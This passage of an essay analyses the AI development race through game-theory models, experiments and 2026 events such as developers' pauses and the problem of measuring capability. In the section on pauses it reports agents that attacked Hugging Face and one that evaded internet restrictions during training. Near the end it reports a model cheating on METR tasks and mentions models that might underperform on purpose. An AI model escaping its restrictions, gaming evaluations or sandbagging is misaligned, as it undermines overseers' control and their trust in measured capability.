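In the model, a common rule would also be hard to keep. If one lab returns to full speed while the other two obey, it arrives 51 months before them, and its chance of the prize rises from 33% to 96%. The chance of disaster rises from 6% to about 40%, but under Gan's payoff formula the lab still gets roughly 40% more than it would by obeying. If one lab slows to the common-rule level on its own, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets just 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

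These calculations measure the temptation to cheat but leave out the deterrent. The oil producers' agreement survives because they can respond to each other's choices, whereas the labs in Gan's model choose only once.

### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

Gan calls the numbers a scenario. The 18 months, the 75% chance of disaster and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that the winner gets half of the industry's final value, computing power doubles every six months and labs discount the future at 3% a year.

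He also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and then works backwards to the contest sensitivity that would make them do so. The 0.075 therefore comes from that assumption and not from market data. A research share of 25% would have given 0.061, and 75% would have given 0.082. The model does show that, in this scenario, impatience and uncounted hazard would be far too weak to explain a race that fast. But because the sensitivity is derived this way, the model can't show that a contest drives real developers.

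The contest explains less of the racing in this model if AI is less dangerous than the scenario assumes. When Gan lowers the chance of disaster at full speed to 25%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if he removes it first and 20% if he removes it second, an average of 44%. When that chance is below about 12%, labs in the model race even without the contest, because impatience and uncounted hazard already push them to full speed. The prize could still be a reason to cheat, since a smaller danger also makes winning safer.

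### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people, rather than the calculating firms of economic theory, respond to a prize. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit of experimental money if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end got 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split them equally. Unsafe choices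 created a risk that the winner, and only the winner, would lose everything. That risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The 100-unit prize far outweighs the other payoffs. In a race of nine rounds with the 90% ceiling, two players who are always safe tie and get 59 each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 99, even after allowing for the danger, while the other gets 8.6. If both are always unsafe, each can expect about 7. Cheating a little is very profitable because a half-step lead is enough to win the prize.

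Participants chose unsafe development 58% of the time. Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered failed. People were no more careful under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% one, and their risk-taking in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player had fallen behind (p = 0.048). A nearly identical regression found a weaker effect (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply to players after a round in which both players had chosen safe. Players who had just chosen unsafe were, if anything, slightly less likely to do so again the further behind they were.

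The rival's last move predicted behaviour much better than falling behind did, so I would give it more weight. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds that a player would choose unsafe were between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression. This suggests that one firm's breach would spread quickly, though the players saw each other's choices after every round, which AI developers can't. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports the same race with AI language models as the players. In the words of its title, the models "show extreme policies", while people vary more.

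### How long a lead lasts

A lead in AI has to last to be a prize worth cheating for, and so far leads have been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capability index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

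Those figures count models, and a company's new model can replace its own old one. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, six new models took the top place from August 2025 to June 2026, but only two took it from a different company. Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI in November 2025, and OpenAI retook the lead 23 days later. The other four were OpenAI models that replaced earlier OpenAI models. So a company's lead has lasted longer than a model's, but it has also been small. On the day in February 2026 when OpenAI released the new leader, Anthropic released a model that scored 0.3 points lower, on an index where the uncertainty around each score is several points.

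Open models are further back. Their four-month lag amounts to 8 index points, which Epoch AI compares to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The market also supports more than one company, since Anthropic and OpenAI both take in billions of dollars a quarter. If this continues, the reward for a short head start is a few months of better sales. In the three-firm example, that is close to the ordinary payoff from cheating, so the agreement is about as stable as it would be without a prize.

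The argument that this could change depends on AI systems doing AI research. In Gan's scenario, research with the same computing power runs ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the beginning. The first half of the capability range takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. By Gan's formulas, a lab four months behind the leader trails by 6% of the range at the start and by more than half of it when the leader reaches the end. A lead that looked trivial in 2026 could therefore be decisive a little later, and frequent lead changes before then would be weak evidence that rivals could still catch up.

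A faster pace also helps followers, though, since they can use the same kind of AI systems, and matching an existing model is probably much cheaper than building it first, for the reasons given in section 2. The dispute is over what the leader can do before followers catch up, and no market has yet provided a test. If the leader can only sell a better product, followers arrive a few months later and prices fall. If it can use that time to secure the chips, customers or political position that followers would need, it can stay ahead even after they match its model.

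Developers don't need to settle the question for it to affect their behaviour. Suppose a firm in the example thinks that cheating would make it certain to arrive first, and that the first to arrive will either take the whole market, worth 25,000, or gain nothing from its lead. The firm gains by cheating if it puts the chance of taking the whole market above about 10%. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company expects to lose unless AI systems come to build better AI systems. That reading suggests that at least one developer puts the chance higher than 10%.

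### Ways to divide the prize

If the prize tempts developers, they could try to make winning matter less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging into joint projects, all of which would lower enmity in their model. In Gan's model, when the winner's share of the industry's value falls from 50% to 25% and the contest sensitivity stays the same, racing labs cut their research share from 50% to 8%. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 49%. That is still far above the 6% under a common rule, so sharing part of the prize would make an agreement easier to keep but would not replace it.

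The most direct way to share the prize is for the developers to own parts of each other. If each of the three firms held a third of all three, it would not matter to any of them which one won. Smaller holdings would reduce the temptation to cheat in proportion. If the winner keeps two-thirds of the prize and the two losers get a sixth each, the gain from winning rather than losing is half the prize, so the temptation is halved. Shares are more secure than promises because the eventual losers own them before the race ends and a court can enforce their rights. Cross-ownership would also give each firm a stake in its rivals' survival, and so a reason to give more weight to the danger it creates for them.

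Existing links between developers fall well short of large mutual ownership. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which reduces Google's loss if Anthropic wins but does nothing for Anthropic if Google wins. Developers that owned large parts of each other would also have less reason to compete on price, so competition authorities would probably object.

A pledge to share profits is easier to make but harder to rely on. Under a windfall clause, which researchers at Oxford worked out in 2020, a company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. The money would go to the public, so each dollar would reduce the temptation less than a dollar paid to rivals. In the example, a winner that gives a third of the prize to charity still gains two-thirds of it by winning. If the same third goes to the losers, the winner gains only half, because it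 would have received a sixth by losing. Both pledges work only if courts can still compel the winner to pay.

OpenAI made a different kind of promise in its 2018 charter. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. This removes the final sprint, when a leader with a rival close behind has the strongest reason to cut corners. But the leader still keeps the whole prize and gains a former rival's help, so developers would have even more reason to be the one that others join. The promise could work better if the joining firm received shares in the leader, which would make it a merger agreed in advance. Having fewer racers helps in any case: with two labs instead of three, the takeoff in Gan's model lasts about 28 months and the chance of disaster is 53%.

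Developers could also remove the prize by publishing their capability research. If every lab released each finding immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule even without the rule. A delay in publishing would give the lab that made the finding a head start of the same length, and keeping any research secret would restart the contest. Published findings would also reach foreign developers, whom Gan leaves out of the model.

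## Shared danger as the reason to hold back

Sharing the prize would reduce what a developer gains by cheating. People who call for a slowdown rely on a different deterrent, the risk that a developer who cheats will be harmed by the result along with everyone else.

A developer that breaks an agreement to hold back capability may gain at its rivals' expense, but it does so by building a more capable system before anyone knows how to control it. In September, Amodei wrote that in six to twelve months a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A much larger disaster could put every developer out of business, including the one that caused it. An oil producer that breaks its quota faces no such risk. When one of the three firms does so,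 it gains 278 and each of its rivals loses as much.

### The three firms with a disaster added

Let *p* be the chance that one firm's breach causes a disaster that wipes out all three firms' earnings in that period and every later one. A firm now compares 833 in every period with 1 − *p* times the earnings from cheating, which are 1,111 once and 625 in every later period. The stability threshold becomes

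**(cheating payoff − cooperative payoff / (1 − *p*)) / (cheating payoff − punishment payoff)**

With no danger, the threshold is 0.57, as before. With a 10% chance of disaster it falls to 0.38, and at 25% it reaches zero, so even a firm that cares only about the current period keeps the agreement without being threatened by its rivals. These figures count only the danger in the period of the breach. If the race after a breakdown is also dangerous, the punishment payoff falls, and so does the threshold.

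Danger can also change the choices of firms that meet only once. The next table uses the payoffs from section 1, where "holding back" means selling 16.7 units and "racing" means selling 25. It adds a 25% chance of losing everything whenever at least one of the three firms races.

| The two rivals | The firm holds back | The firm races |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 833 | 781 |
| One holds back, the other races | 521 | 625 |
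| Both race | 417 | 469 |

In every row of the original table, a firm earned more by breaking the quota. Here, a firm does better by holding back if both rivals hold back, and by racing if either rival races. This is an assurance game, in which restraint by all three firms and racing by all three can both last. All three prefer that everyone hold back, but a firm that holds back while a rival races faces the same danger as if it had raced, and earns less.

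A firm in this position has to guess what its rivals will do. If it thinks each will hold back with the same probability, independently of the other, it should hold back only when that probability is at least 81%. With a 40% chance of disaster, a 50% probability of each rival holding back is enough. Greater danger therefore reduces the trust needed for restraint, but some trust is still necessary.

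The result also depends on whether each additional racing firm adds danger. In the table, one racing firm is as dangerous as three, which makes sense if the danger comes from the most advanced system in existence. If each racing firm instead adds its own 15% risk, a firm does better by racing when its rivals hold back (885 against 833) and by holding back when both rivals race (401 against 384). Game theorists call this a game of chicken, and it gives every firm a reason to let the others hold back.

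In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm that knows its rivals are keeping their word still wants to cheat, so the agreement needs a penalty. In an assurance game, that knowledge is enough to make the firm keep its own word. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a post published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. One would expect this complaint in an assurance game.

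### Fudenberg and Koh's model

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government making them. The paper appeared twelve days after Amodei's first essay.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that pauses keeps what it has built. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed between 0 and 1. The capability frontier is the capability of whichever firm is further ahead. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes the threshold, the firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet.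 The hazard rises with the distance between the frontier and the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's:

**profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)**

In the main numerical example, α is 2, β is 1, the safety threshold moves at speed one half, and the firms discount the future at a rate of 3. Each firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 if both race, and at one half if both pace, meaning they move exactly as fast as the safety threshold.

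A profit that starts at 1 and grows steadily is worth 1/(discount rate − growth rate). Joint pacing from a tie on the safety threshold is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40. In a race the hazard has the same effect as a higher discount rate, because a firm has to survive to collect later profits. The hazard rises as the race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. In the example the effective hazard is 0.9, so joint racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345.

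The paper looks for equilibria in which each firm bases its speed only on the two firms' current capabilities and the current safety threshold, and neither firm can gain by choosing differently. Theorem 1 separates the cases by the size of the effective hazard.

- *Below 0.5, only racing.* Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster than pacing does, by 0.5. A smaller hazard doesn't outweigh that. A firm can also secure at least the joint-racing payoff by racing whatever its rival does, since the rival can't go any faster, so no promise to pace forever would hold.
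- *From 0.5 to 1.0, racing or pacing.* Both firms would be better off pacing together. But a firm that slows alone gives up half of its own growth rate of 2, which is 1.0, while its rival's progress goes on hurting it as before. Racing therefore remains the best reply to a rival that always races.
- *Above 1.0, pacing but not universal racing.* The hazard now costs more than the lost growth. A leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows.

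The middle range is the assurance game again, now with firms that can adjust their speed at any time. The general formulas for the example's two boundaries are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the speed of safety and β is the harm that a rival's progress does to a firm. If β were zero, the boundaries would coincide and the firms would have no coordination problem.

### A leader that slows alone

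Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the problem of trust with an example in which one firm has a small lead. The leader's capability is 0.20, exactly at the safety threshold, and its rival's is 0.10. If the leader paces while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit stays flat until then because the gain from its own progress (2 × 0.5) cancels the loss from its rival's (1 × 1). That period is worth 0.150 to the leader.

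Whether slowing was a mistake depends on what the rival does once the two are level. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race as well, and the rest of the future is worth 0.345, or 0.189 after discounting. The total is then 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 from racing from the start. If the rival starts to pace, the rest is worth 0.40, or 0.220 after discounting, and the total is 0.370.

The leader loses 1.5% if it trusts a rival that goes on racing, and gains 7% if the rival reciprocates. It should therefore slow if it thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to reciprocate. This threshold is low because the lead is small. If the lead were more than about 0.29, roughly three times as large, the leader would earn more by racing forever than by slowing at once, even if it were certain that its rival would pace after catching up.

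The same calculation for other levels of danger shows how the three cases differ. Payoffs are per unit of the leader's starting profit.

| Effective hazard | Both pace from a tie | Both race | The leader slows until a rival that always races catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.389 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.307 |

These numbers illustrate the theorem and don't describe any real company. At a discount rate of 3, a profit one unit of time away is worth about 5% of the same profit today, so either the unit is very long or the firms are very impatient.

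Patience matters less here than in a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard is the same at every distance above the safety threshold, the discount rate has no effect on whether pacing or racing is an equilibrium. Under an oil quota, once the payoffs are fixed, the discount factor determines whether the quota can hold. Patience helps sustain pacing in this model only when the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms give more weight to dangers late in a race.

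Faster safety work also favours pacing. If the threshold moved at 0.75 instead of 0.5, the boundaries would drop to 0.25 and 0.5. The effective hazard in the example would also drop, to about 0.54, because racing firms' lead over safety would grow more slowly. That is still above the new upper boundary, so the example would move from the middle case to the one in which universal racing can't last. If the danger is low enough, though, the racing equilibrium survives however fast safety advances.

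Delay makes an agreement harder to reach. A firm that pauses above the safety threshold is still exposed to the danger until safety catches up, which makes pausing less attractive. In the example, two equally capable firms more than about 0.65 above the threshold do better by racing on than by pausing, although both would have preferred to pace from the start.

### Where the premises fit badly

The frontier has more than two developers, and the model's hazard depends on the most advanced of them, so one firm that keeps racing cancels the benefit of everyone else's restraint. If the payoffs in the leader's example stay the same but the leader needs every rival to reciprocate, the 17% becomes the required probability that all of them do. Each rival must then reciprocate with a probability of 41% if there are two rivals, and 70% if there are five. The published model may better suit the relationship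 between the United States and China, where Fudenberg and Koh suggest it might apply.

The firms also count only their own profits, which could overstate or understate a frontier developer's motive to hold back. Executives who would mind a disaster for other reasons, such as being among its victims, have more reason to slow down. With a constant hazard, a firm that minds a disaster twice as much as the loss of its profits treats a hazard of 0.3 as 0.6, which moves it from the first case to the second. But not every disaster would ruin the developer. OpenAI, for example, stayed in business after its agents attacked Hugging Face. If a disaster cost the firm only a fifth of its future profits, a hazard of 0.9 would count as 0.18, and the firm would race. Many feared harms from AI, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, would fall first on the public.

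When one company's AI model alarms a government, other companies can lose money too. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because it showed similar capabilities. A rival's dangerous model can therefore cost a developer sales long before any disaster, though a few lost weeks are a much weaker deterrent than the permanent loss of all profits in the theoretical model.

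The pacing equilibrium requires the leader to let its rival catch up, because the follower races until the two are level. Nobody has publicly proposed that a leader do this. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. He also argued in November that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the United States should keep its restrictions on exports to China.

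He has another reason to want the lead. He calls his strategy for Anthropic a "race to the top", in which the company shows that careful practices work and rivals copy them, partly because job candidates tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He concedes that the strategy works best for the company in front and that being in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws others into both the race toward better practices and the race toward more powerful AI. A company that believes its lead makes the industry safer will see giving up that lead as a danger in itself. The model cannot represent that belief, because its hazard is the same whichever firm is ahead.

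### When one developer thinks the danger small

Both firms in the model know how large the hazard is, but real developers disagree about it. Suppose one firm puts the effective hazard at 0.3 and the other at 0.9. The first firm values racing at 0.435 and pacing at 0.40, so it races. The second firm would pace if its rival did. Against a rival that always races, however, the example gives it 0.3448 for racing and 0.3396 for pacing, so it races too.

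Greater worry wouldn't help much. At an effective hazard of 1.5, the worried firm slows while it has a lead, but once the sceptic is level with it, the sceptic sets the frontier. The worried firm's speed then no longer affects the danger and slowing would only reduce its income, so it races however frightened its executives are. The same happens in the three-firm table. If one firm thinks the chance of disaster is 5%, it races, and each of the other two then does better by racing as well (625 against 521 if the remaining firm holds back, 469 against 417 if it races). This result depends on danger coming only from the leading system. In Gan's model each lab's own research adds to the hazard, so a lab that slows alone still reduces the danger somewhat.

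Meta is the most obvious candidate for the sceptic among the American developers. According to Hoffman, Zuckerberg wants no part of a slowdown, but Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July petition. The petition is a weak commitment because it asks the US government to help develop tools for slowing down but doesn't ask any company to slow. Nolan reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause. Zhao's signature also doesn't bind Zuckerberg, who sets the company's budget.

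Opinions differ inside Anthropic too. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that one of the company's safety chiefs put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. In the three-firm table, a 10% chance of disaster from a firm's own racing would not hold back a firm that counts only profits, since 90% of 1,042 is still more than 833. The chance would have to be about 20%. A person who also counts the deaths would hold back at 10%.

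Google's position is harder to read. Hassabis has endorsed pacing, and Logan Kilpatrick, one of the company's senior people, said in September that Google was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's second essay. The article also counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Google may think that the danger is small, that its own precautions are good enough, or that it can't slow down while others race, and we can't tell which from its releases.

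An accident can bring opinions closer together, because everyone sees it. In July, Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. By the end of November he was calling for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes him admitting that this was "not a natural position for me". The attack may have raised OpenAI's estimate of the danger more than any argument did. But Amodei warned that people could dismiss it as one company's failure. A rival that did so would have no reason to change its own estimate.

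### What the developers did from July to December 2026

The two companies that talked most about pacing also stopped some of their own work in these months. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and OpenAI shut down the unreleased research model that had taken part. In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

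OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked the pause to an agent in a training run that got past internet restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its assignments in internal tests.

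On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also stopped the general release of new advanced models.

| When | Developer | What it stopped | What came before |
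|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Model training, and the research model involved | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Summer | Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Less severe incidents involving its own models |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent that got past internet restrictions |
| Late September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests |
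| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, by its own account |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Weakness in detecting misuse |

The first four rows look like responses to events. Fear of a disaster could still be the motive, since a firm that has just watched its agents break out of a test environment has good reason to think the hazard is greater than it had assumed. But a company worried about lawsuits, regulators or its reputation would also stop work after an accident. The difference should appear after the repair. A developer that had come to see capability work as more dangerous would work more slowly than before, while one that wanted to fix a fault would return to full speed.

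The only outside measurement of speed covers Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI itself. A company that doubled its speed and then stopped all work for six weeks would still make about as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. Anthropic's delay stops much less than that, because work on existing models continues.

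Stopping a release also differs from slowing capability. It protects customers and the people they might harm, which limits legal claims against the developer, but the developer can keep using the model in its own research. A rule that covered only releases would not have applied to one of the two OpenAI models that took part in the Hugging Face attack, because it was an internal prototype that the company had never planned to release.

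### Whether Anthropic's delay cost it anything

The six-week delay is the best evidence in these months of restraint motivated by fear, because no accident forced it. Amodei presents it as a first step toward the law he wants. The delay is not trivial, since six weeks is nearly as long as the median lead on Epoch AI's index. In Gan's model, a lab's chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to 31% if it falls six weeks behind two evenly matched rivals.

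The TechTrenches blogger doubts that the delay amounted to much. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among the investor risks in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Anthropic said there that the delay was to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. A developer that only wanted to stay ahead would have the same reason to protect them, since a thief could close the gap quickly. Amodei's essay adds a second purpose, alignment, which is the work of making a model behave as people intend.

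The timing also fits Anthropic's plans to sell shares. The company had submitted a confidential draft of its filing before Amodei's first essay, as Outlook India noted at the time. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after that essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The sale raised $81 billion, the most of any stock market debut on record. The delay was announced eleven days after trading began. The products that would impress investors were therefore on the market before the sale, and the delay applied to a model that customers would not have seen for months.

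TechTrenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because investors could read about the delay before they bought and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors did not see the delay as expensive. But the rise is hard to interpret, because index funds had to buy the stock that day when the index provider MSCI added it.

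An earlier episode involved a larger sacrifice. TechTrenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If that is right, a leader let its rivals come closer, which is what Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium requires. This happened months before the Hugging Face attack and before the share sale was imminent. However, Amodei himself estimated the loss, and Anthropic held back only the release.

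The later delay fits the model less well. Google says that Gemini 4 Neon, the last of its four autumn models, ranks first on one index of coding ability, so Anthropic wasn't clearly ahead in November. In the model, a firm that is level with a racing rival gains nothing by slowing alone. A profit-seeking Anthropic would therefore have slowed only if the delay cost it little or if it expected rivals to follow. Or its leaders may care about a disaster for reasons other than profit. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

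Rivals have followed Anthropic's lead on openness but not on slowing down. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators the same day Amodei did, and Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) quotes him as saying that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. In the November post, OpenAI said it would publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, though the figures are commercially sensitive, but it did not offer a delay to match Anthropic's. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 the same month OpenAI paused training at what OpenAI called "a real competitive cost".

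Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if its safety work isn't far enough along by January. An extension while Google and OpenAI release stronger models would hurt Anthropic more than the first six weeks did, and it would be harder to attribute to the share sale, which is over.

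## Measuring capability and detecting cheating

Anthropic's rivals can read that the company has postponed a training run, but they can't see what its researchers are doing in the meantime or how fast its existing models are improving. Members of an agreement to slow down would need to know both, because the promise is worth little if they can't tell whether the others are keeping it.

Oil producers can measure output in barrels, which mean the same thing to every member of OPEC, and oil leaves a country through pipelines and tankers that outsiders can watch. OPEC judges its members' output by outside estimates, since a member that pumps too much has a reason to under-report. Cartel members still hide sales. The economist George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that the main danger to a cartel is secret price-cutting, which the other members can only infer from the customers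 they lose. He concluded that collusion works best against buyers who truthfully report the prices they are offered, such as governments that open sealed bids in public.

Members of a commodity cartel can also see signs of cheating in the price. When one firm in the three-firm example breaks its quota, the price drops from 50 to 33.3, and the two honest firms notice. They can't be sure of the cause, since a fall in demand could lower the price just as much, but they know to investigate. A developer that secretly trains a better model doesn't affect any price until it sells that model.

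### What an agreement could limit

Oil output can be measured in barrels, but AI capability has no comparable unit. Suppose one AI model completes 80% of a set of coding tasks and 40% of a set of biology tasks, and another completes 60% of each. Both average 60%, but the first is more worrying if the danger is hacking, and the second if the danger is an engineered disease. Any single score needs weights, and each developer would favour the weights that leave its own models the most room under a limit. Developers also tend to learn what a model can do only after training it, so a firm could cross a capability limit by accident, whereas an oil producer knows how much it is about to pump.

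An agreement would therefore have to limit something that stands in for capability.

| What the agreement limits | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | Better algorithms, and chips moved from serving customers to research |
| Computing power per training run | Better algorithms, and improvements made after the main run |
| Share of computing power spent on capability research | Capability work that a developer labels as safety work |
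| Test results | Skills nobody tested, and models that cheat or do badly on purpose |
| Releases | Models that a developer uses only internally |

Leaving out better algorithms is a significant omission. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute, the amount of computation used for training, was not the reason. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it called that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A rule that held training compute to its old rate of growth would have allowed all of the acceleration.

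A limit on releases would also have missed the acceleration. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR published its findings on 5 November. Counting the newest models, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The company's published figure, which left them out, was 1.7. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

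Limiting the share of computing power spent on capability research would come closest to what Gan's model requires, where the common rule allows 0.06%. The limit would be very hard to check because an inspector would have to sort nearly every experiment in the company into capability work or safety work, and many experiments are both.

### Three scores for one model

Test results look like the most direct measure of capability, and METR's time horizon is among the best known. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that this is not how long the AI itself runs. METR estimates the horizon from the model's successes and failures on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

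In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). Cheating means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it. The measured horizon depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
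|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and it lies beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts isn't a sensible compromise, because it throws away data from several of the longest tasks. According to R&D World, the 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

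If an agreement had told developers to stop work on any model with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been well under the limit by METR's usual rule but well over it by the other two. The usual rule lowers the score of a model that cheats. That makes sense for judging whether a model is useful, since customers don't want a model that cheats, but under a cap it would give a developer close to the limit less reason to stop its model from cheating.

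The problem affected more than one model. In November, METR's staff reported on several public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### A limit set by perplexity

Perplexity is a measure of capability with no tasks to cheat on. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should agree on limits based partly on perplexity and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November OpenAI endorsed the idea, calling perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for shared thresholds.

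A model's perplexity depends on its predictions of a text. The model reads one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives every possible next token a probability. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

**log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)**

If a model gave the right token a probability of 50% in one place and 25% in another, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39)/2, or 1.04. Perplexity, for which lower is better, is *e* raised to that number, or about 2.8, so the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

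OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token was about 37% at a score of 0.99 and 47% at 0.76.

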